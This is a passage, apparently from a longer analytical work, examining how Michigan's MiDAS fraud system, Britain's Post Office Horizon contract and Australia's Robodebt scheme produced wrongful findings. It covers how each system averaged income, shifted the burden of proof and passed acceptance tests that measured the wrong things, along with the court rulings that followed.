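Only the first question asked about intent, and answering "No" to it had no effect. The list had no option for people who believed they met the conditions for benefits. An honest claimant could easily choose "I needed the money", since that is why most people claim. Two of the other answers that led to a fraud finding suggested that someone else had made the false statement. The form left space for an explanation, but according to Batchelder, the explanation made no difference unless the claimant had also chosen "Other".

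Claimants had ten days to return the form if they used online accounts and fourteen if they used the post. The US Department of Labor later reviewed a set of intentional misrepresentation cases and found that most were based on a failure to return the form. But people may not reply because they have moved, no longer check an old account or do not realise the letter matters, so a missing reply in 2015 is very weak evidence of what somebody intended when reporting wages in 2013.

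MiDAS usually issued its findings at night. In one claimant's file, the case went from awaiting a decision to closed within several seconds. The claimant then received a notice that began, "Your actions indicate you intentionally misled and/or concealed information". The notice gave no reason for concluding that the conduct was intentional. A claimant who did not appeal within 30 days received a demand for payment. If the claimant did not pay, the agency could take the money from tax refunds and wages.

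In some cases, staff opened the investigation, recorded that no reply had arrived or issued the finding themselves. But they applied the same "logic trees", or branching if-then rules, that MiDAS used. These rules required a finding of fraud when a claimant did not reply, so having an examiner decide the case did not bring back the question of intent.

Besides omitting the element of intent, the design used quarterly wages instead of weekly ones, the proper unit of assessment. It also shifted the burden of proof. The agency was supposed to establish fraud, but under the logic trees claimants had to answer correctly to avoid a fraud finding.

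### How many findings survived

The agency turned off automated fraud decisions in August 2015. That November, the Department of Labor reported that Michigan had violated federal law, partly by finding wilful misrepresentation without having staff assess credibility and intent. The agency later agreed to review the findings as part of a settlement in another lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*.

The Michigan Talent Investment Agency published the final results of the review in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The review covered 62,784 cases from October 2013 to August 2015, involving 49,910 people penalized for fraud. It left out 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals. The total number of reversals comes from *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, published by SBAM, a small-business association.

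| How the agency first handled the case | Cases | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved by computer | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All reviewed cases | 62,784 | 43,928 (70%) |

The Associated Press (2017) had earlier reported an error rate of 93%. That figure came from the first stage of the review, when the state reversed 20,965 of 22,427 findings, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The 85% figure covers more cases, so it is the better estimate for all computer-resolved cases.

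The size of that group depends on what counts as automated. The agency had estimated that only about 14.8% of its findings might be "auto-adjudicated", but the 40,195 computer-resolved cases make up 64% of those in the final review. Part of the difference may come from how people classified cases that a staff member opened and MiDAS then decided.

The reversal rates also do not show exactly how much better investigators were than the computer, because the agency did not assign cases at random. Claimants who did not reply could receive an automatic finding, while a person had to review the cases of those who chose "Other". The reviewers also overturned every finding that rested on a failure to reply. A reversal therefore means that the agency lacked adequate grounds for its finding, and some of these claimants may still have committed fraud. Two of the five named claimants in the *Cahoo* lawsuit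 later admitted fraud in agreements with the agency, although one of them had testified that the false report was a mistake.

Even so, 44% of investigators' findings were reversed. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives reasons for the first 6,872 reversals in cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had relied on wages averaged over a quarter, the same unreliable evidence the computer used.

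Across the whole review, however, the agency said that most reversals involved people who had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. In those cases, MiDAS correctly detected an overpayment but wrongly classified it as fraud. A test that measured only how accurately the system detected overpayments would have counted these cases as successes.

### Who chose the rules

Michigan hired CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy, to help write the request for proposals. CSG later ran the project office and advised the agency on detecting fraud. In August 2011, the state hired FAST Enterprises to adapt its GenTax software for unemployment insurance. FAST also agreed to develop templates for letters and questionnaires and to train staff. The claimants initially also sued a third company, SAS Institute, but it was no longer a defendant by December 2020.

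The request for proposals required a system that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". When someone did not return a questionnaire, the system had to issue a determination "based on existing information". That wording removed the examiner but did not require a finding of fraud. If the existing information was only a mismatch in wages, the system could have found an overpayment without finding fraud. The rule that inferred intent from a failure to respond came from the logic trees.

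The agency wrote those trees. Clayton Tierney, who led the project for the state, testified that the agency had exclusive control over them and that FAST wrote the code. Lawson, of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, recounted this testimony in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, another ruling from December 2020. An agency team drafted the questionnaire, but witnesses disagreed about whether FAST's employees had helped with the wording.

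CSG's advice made some problems worse and might have prevented others. It recommended averaging wages when an employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible information. It also urged the agency to "reverse" a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because of the harsh penalties, and suggested removing some of the answers that led to a finding of no fraud. The agency adopted the averaging but ignored CSG's advice to state clearly on the questionnaire that the inquiry concerned fraud, and to have an examiner review the system's recommended decisions. Even that review would have put some pressure on examiners to agree with the computer, since they would have needed a manager's approval to decide against its recommendation.

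Stephen Geskey, a lawyer and former director of the agency, testified that while at the agency he had repeatedly advised a director against using the trees to find fraud. He thought that fraud findings needed "competent material and substantial evidence". The court record does not make clear which director he advised.

### Building what the customer ordered

FAST argued that it had followed the agency's directions in good faith and should not be liable for the result. Judge Lawson rejected this defence in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, decided in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in 2021. He explained that good faith can protect a private company that relies on a law courts later strike down, but not one that merely follows a client's orders. Michigan law already required the agency to "designate representatives" to examine claims and determine the facts, and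 a computer program was not a representative. FAST had also promised that its system would comply with state and federal law.

FAST and CSG also denied that they had caused the claimants' losses. Lawson left this to a jury. CSG had helped write the request for proposals and recommended averaging, so a jury could find that wrongful decisions were a foreseeable result of its advice. Lawson found FAST's argument stronger, because the company may have had very little control over the agency's policies. But FAST had built the system and agreed to share some responsibility for its legality, so he allowed the claim against it to continue too.

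These rulings established that the suppliers could face trial but did not find them liable. The two federal appeals concerned state officials. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit allowed a due process claim against agency officials to proceed. In 2023, after the parties had gathered evidence, the same court ruled two to one for the two remaining supervisors. It held that no earlier case had clearly established that the questionnaires and notices were unlawful when claimants could appeal before the state took any money. The majority still thought it made no sense to let a computer program make findings that "require assessing a claimant's intent". The claims against FAST and CSG were still pending.

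The suppliers' defence is persuasive on who removed intent from the test, because the agency had the final say over the rules. It is weaker on whether FAST delivered everything it owed. The company had promised to automate decisions and to comply with the law, but it could not do both with these logic trees. It could demonstrate the automation on a screen, but checking compliance required someone to compare the trees with the statute.

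FAST can fairly reply that a software company should not overrule a public agency's interpretation of its own law. The agency's director kept defending automated decisions as lawful even after a federal official told her otherwise. But without claiming authority to interpret the law, FAST could still have asked which rule in the system established intent.

### The claim against the state

Other claimants sued the agency itself in the state courts, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. In 2019, the Michigan Supreme Court held that the time limit for suing started when the agency took a claimant's property, not when it sent the fraud notice. In the federal case, the delay before the agency took any money helped the supervisors instead, because it gave claimants a chance to appeal first.

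In 2022, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that the claimants could seek damages from the state for violations of their due process rights under Michigan's constitution. The state agreed that October to settle the case for $20 million. FAST and CSG were not defendants, so the settlement did not determine how responsible they were.

### Testing for intent

Suppose the agency had tested MiDAS only against its logic trees. A tester would create a wage mismatch, let the deadline pass without a reply and check that the system issued a fraud finding. The system would pass because the expected result already contained the legal mistake, as the wrong labels for the ambulances did in the park example.

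A better test would begin with the statute. A lawyer who had not seen the logic trees would write cases that included what each claimant knew, and decide the correct result for each. Some pairs of cases should have identical records but different facts. For example, one Mary Doe is out of work in January and earns $1,300 in March, while another earns $100 every week of the quarter and deliberately hides it. Both employers report $1,300 for the quarter, and neither woman answers the questionnaire.

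MiDAS would receive the same data about both women, so it would have to give the same result for both, either wrongly accusing the first of fraud or missing fraud by the second. Better code cannot solve this, because the record lacks the information that distinguishes the two cases. The correct result for both is that the evidence does not yet establish fraud and somebody needs to find out more. The test would therefore have revealed a fault in the requirement to decide every type of case "without staff intervention".

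Other tests could have checked the separate parts of a finding.

| What the agency needed to establish | What MiDAS used | A test that would reveal the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant worked during a week of benefits | One-thirteenth of the quarter's wages | Take cases with known weekly wages, average them and compare the results |
| The claimant gave false information | A mismatch with the employer's report | Enter a case where the employer made the mistake |
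| The claimant acted knowingly or with intent | Certain answers, or silence | Change the answer about intent from "Yes" to "No" and see whether the result ever changes |
| The claimant had a fair chance to respond | A message to the last known address | Return the letter as undeliverable and see whether the case stops |

Testing the system by changing only the answer about intent would have taken a few minutes and required no legal training. But a failed test would have helped only if the agency had made passing it a condition of accepting the system. Officials who had already dismissed Geskey's advice might have approved the system anyway, so someone outside the project would have needed the power to reject it.

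At the end of 2016, the Michigan Legislature passed *MI HB4982* (2016), which requires additional notice and examination before a fraud finding. The agency can no longer find fraud solely because a computer has identified a discrepancy. Whether an examiner makes a difference still depends on their instructions, since MiDAS's examiners also had to treat silence as fraud.

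## The Post Office's Horizon contract

In Britain, the Post Office started installing the Horizon computer system in its branches in 1999. A mismatch between Horizon's total and the cash in a branch could lead to prison, much as a mismatch between two sets of wage records in Michigan could lead to a finding of fraud. According to Elkington (2024), courts convicted over 900 people of theft and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on the basis of Horizon's faulty data.

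Horizon only kept accounts, whereas MiDAS itself issued findings of fraud, so nobody had to restate the law of theft in Horizon's specification. The contract dealt with how often errors occurred across thousands of branches, but the Post Office then used the accounts as evidence that particular people had committed crimes.

### How a shortfall became a debt

Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches under contracts with the Post Office. Every week, they had to complete a "cash account". Horizon added up the week's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. The subpostmaster counted what was there, and any missing cash was a shortfall.

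A shortfall could mean that somebody had stolen money, that a clerk had given a customer too much change, or that Horizon had recorded a transaction wrongly. The standard subpostmaster's contract made some distinction between these causes, holding subpostmasters liable for losses from their own "negligence, carelessness or error" and for losses their assistants caused. In practice, the Post Office usually demanded the money unless the subpostmaster could explain the shortfall. This removed the question of fault and put the burden of proof on subpostmasters, who could not see inside the system.

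The Post Office also brought its own prosecutions in England and Wales, without going through the police or the Crown Prosecution Service. It therefore investigated the losses it claimed to have suffered and decided on the charges.

At first, a subpostmaster could move an unexplained shortfall into a suspense account while someone looked into it. The Post Office removed this option in 2003, according to *Third Witness Statement of Anthony Oppenheim* (Oppenheim, 2024), submitted to the public inquiry into the scandal. Oppenheim had managed the Horizon contract for the supplier, ICL Pathway, but learned of the change only from another witness. As he understood it, the Post Office wanted to recover cash faster.

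Oppenheim thought that without the suspense account, a subpostmaster with an unexplained shortfall on a Wednesday evening had four choices: to get the supplier to find and fix the fault before midnight, to pay the money and hope to recover it, to enter false figures so that the account balanced, or to close the branch. Anyone who entered false figures could be charged with false accounting, even if the shortfall had never been real.

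A criminal court may convict only if it is sure the defendant is guilty. The Horizon contract had measures that sound related to whether a court can be sure, but they measured other things.

| What the prosecution had to prove in a theft case | Nearest measure in the Horizon contract |
|---|---|
| Money was really missing | The percentage of branch accounts that differed from a total the Post Office calculated separately |
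| The defendant took it, and not somebody else | None |
| The defendant acted dishonestly | None |
| All of this beyond reasonable doubt | The number of data errors found each week across the whole network |

### The mismatched accounts

Horizon began as a joint project with the Department of Social Security, which wanted to pay benefits through post offices. The department withdrew in May 1999. That July, the Post Office and ICL Pathway signed a new contract, the Codified Agreement. Pathway belonged to ICL, a British computer company owned by Japan's Fujitsu, and Fujitsu Services later took over the contract. Patterson (2024), in *Fourth Corporate Statement of Fujitsu Services Limited*, notes that the contract was unusual because the two sides signed it partway through development and testing. About 200 branches were already using early versions.

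During the trial, Horizon sent the Post Office each branch's individual transactions and its finished cash account. A central Post Office system called Transaction Information Processing (TIP) added up the transactions and compared the total with the account. In July 1999, staff reported that the two did not always match. This became Acceptance Incident 376.

In papers that Baines (1999) faxed to the Post Office's lawyers, the staff who wrote up the incident warned that a subpostmaster might have to pay for an error due to "system failure rather than human failure". They also noted that they lacked the resources to check every mismatch.

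The Post Office rated the incident high severity, while Pathway rated it low at first and then medium. Pathway had found six cases in two weeks, or about 1% of the trial branches each week. It agreed that this rate was far too high for a network of 20,000 branches, where it would mean about 200 mismatched accounts a week. Pathway proposed closing the incident once the rate had fallen to 0.1%.

Pathway said that most of the affected branch accounts were correct. A program called the harvester collected transactions for the Post Office and rejected any record with a missing field, such as a start time. This left the Post Office's copy incomplete, but the branch's own account still included the transaction. In at least one case, however, a change to the data about a product made Horizon leave transactions out of the branch account.

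In September, Pathway asked an independent expert to support a medium rating. *Acceptance Proposal for Acceptance Incident 376* (Dicks, 1999) argued the company's case under a criterion that required it to "support interface" between Horizon and TIP. The criterion did not cover whether a subpostmaster's account was correct. A harvester fault that harmed no branch and a missing transaction that created a false debt both counted only as failures of the connection.

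The comparison could also miss errors that affected both sets of figures. If Horizon recorded a customer's £500 deposit twice at the counter, both copies would appear in the list of transactions and in the cash account, so the totals would match. But Horizon's figure for the branch's cash would be £500 too high, and the subpostmaster would face a £500 shortfall.

### How Horizon passed

The two sides agreed in August 1999 that Horizon had not passed its acceptance tests. On 24 September they signed the Second Supplemental Agreement, under which acceptance "shall be deemed to have been achieved", although 13 incidents were still open, including incident 376 (Ostberg, 1999, *Documents relating to the Second Supplemental Agreement*). Pathway had to use "reasonable endeavours" to resolve them. The Post Office authorised the national roll-out, and the first progress payment for it was £90 million.

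The Post Office kept the right to postpone the second stage of the roll-out, due in January 2000, if Pathway missed certain targets. One target was that from 3 October to 14 November, no more than 0.6% of cash accounts could contain a mismatch. In a network of 17,000 branches, 0.6% is 102 accounts a week. The limit was six times the mismatch rate at which Pathway had proposed closing the incident in August.

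Other conditions were stricter. The agreement allowed no mismatch from a cause that Pathway had already reported as fixed, and Pathway had to analyse every new cause. Until new automatic checks were shown to work, the Post Office would compare the two sets of figures every week, and Pathway would pay £228,000 plus £229 for each discrepancy. Pathway also had to help satisfy the Post Office's auditors that the problem did not require a warning in the Post Office's own accounts. The agreement had no similar provision for a subpostmaster who doubted a branch account.

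By January, both sides acknowledged that at least one November target had been missed. The Post Office still gave up its right to suspend the roll-out. Post Office Counters and ICL Pathway's *Third Supplemental Agreement* (2000), signed on 19 January, instead required improvements to the help desk and further controls on errors.

It also changed the last stage of the test for incident 376. The limit stayed at 0.6%, but the measurement period now ran from 2 December to 12 January instead of starting in October. The test also excluded some mismatches. These included mismatches that new controls on product data would have prevented, if the Post Office thought Pathway would probably deploy the controls by 24 January.

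Oppenheim puts the rate just before acceptance at 0.06%, a tenth of the limit. He regards this as a real improvement, especially as branches handled more than twice as many transactions over Christmas. But he adds that the Post Office had stopped changing its product data, as it did every Christmas, because changes could disrupt the network. Errors increased again when the changes resumed. The final test therefore measured Horizon during a pause in one of the main sources of error.

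### Twenty errors a week

After acceptance, the contract set a weekly threshold for "Data Errors", which were errors in a branch's cash account or in the transaction records that Pathway sent to the Post Office. If in one week Pathway discovered more than 20 of these errors after it had sent the records, it had to review its checks with the Post Office and look for the causes.

Oppenheim calls 20 errors a maximum, but under the agreement a twenty-first error led to a review and was not a breach, and it carried no penalty for exceeding the limit. Pathway did have to pay the Post Office, though not the branch, £100 or £150 for each error it reported for manual correction, unless it sent corrected data within five working days of the error.

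Twenty errors a week among 17,000 branches is a weekly rate of about 0.12%. Oppenheim multiplied the 20 over the 15 years from 2000 to 2015 and got about 15,000 errors (20 × 52 × 15 = 15,600). If Pathway had repaired a tenth of them wrongly, about 1,500 cash accounts would have been false.

Oppenheim's calculation illustrates what the contract tolerated, and the actual number of errors each week could have been higher or lower than 20. He chose the 10% himself. He also assumed that the same threshold applied for 15 years, although the two sides restructured the contract at the end of 2002 and replaced the original system with Horizon Online in 2010.

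Under Oppenheim's assumptions, even a weekly error rate of 0.12% would probably affect most branches at some point. If 15,600 errors fell at random on 17,000 branches, each branch would have an average of 0.92 errors over the period, and the chance that a given branch had at least one would be 1 − e^(−0.92), or about 60%.

The threshold also applied only to errors that somebody had discovered. A supplier that investigated fewer complaints would find fewer errors and stay further below 20.

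### Errors that did not count

Discovered errors did not count towards the 20 if the agreement classed them as "Not Data Errors". This category covered errors caused by invalid data that branch staff typed in, and errors in product data that the Post Office had supplied and Pathway had applied correctly. Pathway still had to report these errors and help the Post Office investigate them, but it did not have to correct them or pay for them.

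The exclusion had a good reason. Pathway could not control what a clerk typed or what the Post Office wrote in its product data, and it would have charged more to cover errors from either source. But the line between its errors and other people's was not purely factual. One class of excluded error consisted of incidents that "the parties" treated as Not Data Errors, including a problem with plus and minus signs that arose because the two sides had not fully agreed what the signs meant.

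Even a software fault could be left out of the count if the subpostmaster had committed the account despite a warning that receipts and payments did not match, and the Post Office and Pathway had agreed on a workaround that would have corrected the problem. The definition did not require anyone to have told the subpostmaster about the workaround.

Oppenheim suggests that up to 90% of incorrect accounts may have come from errors in product data or in the way Pathway distributed it, because the error rate fell by about that much over Christmas. If the full 90% had been excluded from the count, a week with 20 counted errors would have had 200 in total. The excluded share was probably lower, because errors that Pathway made in distributing the data still counted. The 90% estimate is also weakly supported, since it relies on a single Christmas.

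He also fears that the exclusion encouraged support staff to blame isolated problems on the user. As a safeguard against this, the agreement required Pathway to treat an error as a Data Error for the purpose of correcting it while the cause was unclear. This could help only if somebody accepted that there might be an error.

Pathway sometimes had to correct errors without knowing what had caused them. Under paragraph 3.6.12, it was to "make such assumption" as it needed and promptly inform the Post Office. Oppenheim finds it very surprising that anyone who knew about this paragraph could have thought Horizon's evidence safe beyond reasonable doubt. He goes too far in saying that Pathway needed nobody's agreement, since other paragraphs required the Post Office's consent before Pathway electronically corrected a record it had already transmitted. Alternatively, Pathway could send the Post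 Office a report so that the Post Office could key in the correction. But Oppenheim is right that nobody had to ask the subpostmaster, who might have known what had happened at the counter.

### Why the average says little about one defendant

The Post Office prosecuted people whose accounts showed a shortfall, and software errors were one cause of shortfalls. So if Horizon made an error in only 0.12% of accounts, it would be reasonable to give a branch picked at random a 99.88% chance of having a correct account, but not to assume the same for a defendant.

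Suppose that in one week Horizon creates false shortfalls at two branches, and that cash is really missing from 18 others. Each of the 20 shortfalls investigators see has a 10% chance of being false, although Horizon has wrongly charged only 0.012% of the 17,000 branches. In general, if e branches have false shortfalls and t branches have real ones, the chance that a given shortfall is false is e / (e + t). This does not depend on the size of the network, so adding thousands of branches with correct accounts would not make a defendant's shortfall any more likely to be real.

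The other 90% is not the probability of guilt either, because the 18 branches with missing cash include those where a clerk miscounted or an assistant stole. A prosecutor would need evidence from the particular case, such as the person's bank records, to tell these cases apart.

Errors might also be spread unevenly. Oppenheim points out that a fault affecting many branches would have become obvious within minutes, because help desks would have received many similar calls. A fault that depended on an unusual sequence of actions, or on product data sent to only a few branches, would have been much harder to spot. Under the contract, Pathway had to notify the Post Office immediately if an error was likely to affect more than 100 branches in a week. A subpostmaster whose branch was the only one with a problem had no such protection and was less likely to be believed.

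Oppenheim defends the supplier partly by arguing that it could not have installed Horizon in 300 branches a week if faults had been widespread. That is plausible, but it doesn't rule out rare faults, and a rare fault is enough to get an innocent person convicted.

### Following the script

A subpostmaster with a shortfall would normally call the help desk. The help desk's performance was another of the 13 open incidents, and the two supplemental agreements set different standards for it.

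| | September 1999 | January 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Getting through to an expert | Skilled staff answer every call about cash accounts | First-line staff answer; 95% of calls that need an expert go to one immediately, and the rest get a call back within 20 minutes |
| Solving the problem | Staff deal with every such call satisfactorily the first time, and no branch has to call twice about the same problem in one accounting period | Pathway uses "reasonable endeavours" to give advice that adequately resolves each issue |
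| Following the script | 95% of all calls | 95% of calls about cash accounts |

The first version was unrealistic, because no help desk can solve every problem on the first call. But the replacement greatly weakened the requirement to solve problems. The Post Office could not claim damages or end the contract if the supplier failed to meet it. The advice also had to resolve the issue in a way that did not "hinder completion of the cash account", even if the subpostmaster needed to stop and find out why money was missing.

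The requirement to follow scripts became more precise. The Post Office would listen to recorded calls and count how many followed the script. Its sampling method had to ensure that, in the long run, no more than 5% of the failures it recorded were false. If the two sides disagreed about the statistics, they would consult a particular chapter of a business textbook. Pathway therefore had written protection against being unfairly found to have missed its target, while the subpostmaster on the call had no comparable protection.

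As in Indiana, the parties had tied money to what they could easily count. Oppenheim says that Pathway faced penalties for missing the script target, and that the Post Office had to approve the scripts. He concludes that staff who told callers "You are the only one with this problem" were using words the Post Office had either approved or written. Good scripts could still have helped callers, and the January agreement required new ones for discrepancies, along with more training. But a recorded call would have counted as a success even if the adviser had perfectly followed a bad script.

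### "Evidentially admissible"

Requirement 829 of the contract obliged Pathway to "ensure that all relevant information is evidentially admissible". *Horizon System Audit Manual (CSR)* (Holmes, 2000), a draft by Pathway's audit manager, describes how Pathway would do this and gives the requirement the title "Prosecution Support".

Horizon kept a record of each transaction, along with events such as log-ons. A program gathered the records into files and calculated a checksum for each file, a number that depends on the file's contents. It then copied the files to tape. When somebody retrieved a file, the program calculated the checksum again. If the two numbers matched, the file had almost certainly not changed since the first calculation. The check could not show whether a transaction was correct when Horizon first recorded it. If Horizon had recorded a deposit twice, the file would contain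 both entries and still pass the check.

Admissibility is also a low bar. In *Regulating the Evidentiary Use of AI in Criminal Proceedings*, Fortson (2023) writes that English courts generally admit relevant evidence. They exclude evidence that is demonstrably unreliable, but Fortson asks who has to show that it is unreliable. A court can admit a record and still find that it proves very little.

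A fair prosecution would have needed much more than the sealed files. Oppenheim lists the records of the help desk and the engineers behind it, which the audit manual left out. Those records could show whether the subpostmaster had reported the problem, whether other branches had reported similar ones, and whether anybody had altered the account. A defence lawyer would also have wanted the list of known software errors and the history of changes to product data.

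Subpostmasters had no contractual right to the audit trail. The manual required outsiders who needed it as evidence to go through the Post Office's internal auditors, only about two of whom would be able to request an extract. A subpostmaster prosecuted by the Post Office therefore had to ask the Post Office for the data that might show its case was wrong.

Richard Roll, a former support engineer, told the inquiry how staff had regularly corrected errors. His account shocked Oppenheim, who wrote that if engineers had made changes under a subpostmaster's identity, the audit trail could no longer show who had done what and would have been unsafe to use in a prosecution.

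Oppenheim does not believe that the Post Office told him it intended to prosecute subpostmasters. In 2022 he had told the inquiry that he knew the Post Office could bring private prosecutions and that Pathway had to supply audit trails for them, but that he did not know any were under way. He withdrew that statement after hearing other witnesses. As a former executive of the supplier, he has an interest in placing responsibility on the Post Office. The audit manual also counts somewhat against him. It provides for cases where a branch manager is "under fraud investigation", so at least some people at Pathway knew in January 2000 that Horizon's data might be used against branch managers. His arithmetic and his quotations from the contract do not depend on his memory, because anyone can check them against the text.

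### The presumption that the computer was right

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing the rule because computers had become so complex that a certificate of good working order often meant little, and because the rule could exclude good evidence over a technicality. Parliament repealed it with effect from April 2000, three months after the Third Supplemental Agreement.

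Courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. In principle, a defendant only had to raise a real doubt, and the prosecution would have to prove that the computer was reliable. But a subpostmaster needed to know about other errors to raise that doubt, and the Post Office and its supplier held those records.

The presumption makes sense for a simple device that many independent people use and test. It made much less sense for Horizon in 2000, when the two companies had just signed an agreement on how to classify, correct and pay for its errors.

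Alan Bates and more than 500 other claimants sued the Post Office. In December 2019, in *Bates v Post Office*, Mr Justice Fraser found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". Bugs had created false shortfalls in branch accounts many times, and the supplier's staff could change those accounts remotely. The Post Office's expert witness had used average rates to argue that bugs were very unlikely to explain the claimants' losses. Fraser rejected the calculation because the expert could not support its assumptions.

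In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 criminal convictions before it. In those cases, the prosecution had depended on Horizon, and the Post Office had failed to investigate properly or to disclose what it knew about the system's problems. The court held that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall shown by Horizon as a real loss and leaving defendants to prove otherwise. It upheld the other three convictions because Horizon's reliability had not been essential to them.

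Reviewing the remaining cases one at a time would have taken years, so in May 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed hundreds of convictions at once. The first volume of the public inquiry's report, published in July 2025, dealt with compensation and the harm to subpostmasters and their families, and left the causes of the scandal for a later volume.

In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the presumption. PROBabLE Futures' *Submission in response to Call for Evidence* (2025) proposed shifting the burden to the prosecution and its expert witnesses. It recommended different levels of scrutiny for complex probabilistic systems, partly automated technologies, and regulated devices that follow fixed rules, so that simple devices would not all need certificates again. Horizon would be hard to place in these categories because it followed fixed rules, as a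 speed camera does, but no regulator had tested it, and ordinary bugs made it unreliable, not a complex statistical method.

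## Robodebt: annual income in place of fortnightly income

From 2015 to 2019, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the Australian government used annual tax records to claim that hundreds of thousands of people had received too much in benefits. People who disagreed had to prove they had not been overpaid, much as subpostmasters had to explain the shortfalls that Horizon showed. Government employees devised Robodebt and set it up, whereas private suppliers did much of the work in Indiana, Michigan and the Post Office.

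The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits under the name Centrelink, designed and ran the scheme. A separate Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy and the underlying legislation.

### A fairly precise test

Under the Social Security Act 1991, the amount people received depended on their actual income in each fortnight. This was meant to support people when they needed it, such as in a fortnight when they earned nothing. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, explained this in an overview that the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints.

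This test leaves much less to judgement than "intent" or "refuses to cooperate". It could still be awkward to apply, because irregular earnings do not always line up with Centrelink's fortnights, but payslips will usually settle the question. Robodebt used the wrong unit of assessment, income over a longer period instead of income in each fortnight, so the loss did not come from vague wording. It also shifted the burden of proof. The government needed evidence of an overpayment before it could raise a debt, and a person's failure to answer a letter was not evidence of one.

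### From the tax office to the debt collector

Employers told the Australian Taxation Office how much they had paid each worker and over what period, but they could give the period as the whole financial year. Human Services compared these figures with the income people had declared while on benefits. For the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13, it identified 866,857 possible overpayments.

The department then wrote to the people concerned and told them to explain the difference online. The letters used phrases such as "You need to tell us", although it had not issued them under any of its legal powers to demand information. Staff left out the compliance division's phone number so that people would have to use the website. Many letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that former recipients no longer checked. In trials in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact.

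People who logged in saw an employer's name, a period and a total. If the total was right for the year, an honest person would confirm it. The department did not warn them that it would then divide the total evenly among the fortnights in the period and treat the result as their income. It did the same for people who did not reply or whose explanation it did not accept. By 27 January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

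The system recorded an overpayment wherever the average exceeded what a person could earn without losing benefit. The debt notice did not explain the calculation. It could include a 10% penalty, which the department called a "recovery fee". The department could lawfully charge this fee only if it found that the person had failed to report a change in income, and it inferred that failure from the average as well.

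The department took repayments out of people's current benefits. People who no longer received benefits had to agree to a repayment plan. If they did not respond, the department could send debt collectors or take their tax refunds.

### What staff did before

Human Services had matched tax records for years before Robodebt, and a mismatch is reasonable grounds for an inquiry. The Royal Commission described how the department changed its use of these records.

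| | Before Robodebt | Under Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | About 20,000 a year, chosen for the size of the mismatch and the likelihood of overpayment | 866,857 from three financial years, with later years added |
| The tax record | A reason to open the file | Enough to raise a debt |
| Who obtained detailed pay records | Staff asked the recipient, then required employers to supply them | The recipient |
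| Averaging | Limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement | Automatic, unless the department accepted other information |
| Contact with staff | A compliance officer handled the case | As little as possible |

From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 letters a week, as many as the files staff had previously reviewed in a year. The department could not have obtained payslips from employers at that rate without many more staff, and avoiding staff costs was central to the expected savings.

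Recipients were badly placed to take over the task of collecting pay records. Some of the jobs had ended five years earlier, and some employers had since closed. The department's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Employers could ignore a former worker's request for old records, but they could not lawfully ignore the department when it used its statutory powers.

### A worked example

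Suppose someone works for half the financial year, earning A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job. The person spends the other 13 fortnights on Newstart, then the unemployment benefit, and correctly reports no income. The employer tells the tax office that it paid A$26,000 and gives the whole financial year as the period. Both records are true, but averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight.

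In 2012, a single person without children received about A$490 a fortnight on Newstart. The first A$62 of fortnightly income did not affect the benefit. Income between A$62 and A$250 reduced it by 50 cents in the dollar, and income above A$250 reduced it by 60 cents. A fortnightly income of A$1,000 therefore reduced the benefit by 0.5 × 188 + 0.6 × 750 = A$544, more than the whole benefit.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on Newstart |
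|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | A$0 | A$490 |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | A$0 | A$490 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | A$0 | A$0 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$490 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent debt is A$6,370, or A$7,007 with the penalty, but the person owes nothing. This calculation leaves out the Working Credit, which let some people keep more of their benefit when they started earning.

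A second person who earned A$1,000 every fortnight of the year, claimed Newstart for 13 fortnights and declared no income would really owe A$6,370. As with Michigan's quarterly wages, the two people's records would be identical. But if the first person's employer had given the exact dates of the job, averaging over that period would have assigned A$2,000 to each fortnight worked and created no debt.

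Averaging can also hide a real overpayment. If someone on Newstart all year earns A$400 in every second fortnight, the correct reduction in their payment is A$184 in those fortnights and nothing in the others. Averaging treats this as A$200 every fortnight and reduces each payment by A$69, which is A$46 too little over each pair of fortnights. But people often leave benefits because they have found work, so their average income over the year tends to be higher than their income while on benefits, and averaging then overstates what they owe.

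Deanna Amato's case closely resembled the first example. She told the Royal Commission that she had worked full time for the first six months of the financial year, then stopped to study and claimed Austudy, a benefit for older students. The department averaged her income over all twelve months and demanded about A$2,900. After she went to court, it recalculated the debt as A$1.48, according to a news report reposted by the AI Incident Database.

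### How many people had steady earnings

Averaging over a year would have been harmless if most people on benefits earned the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, a social security researcher at the Australian National University, tested whether they did for the Royal Commission, using government data from 2010–11 to 2018–19, and summarised his findings in an article republished by Austaxpolicy.

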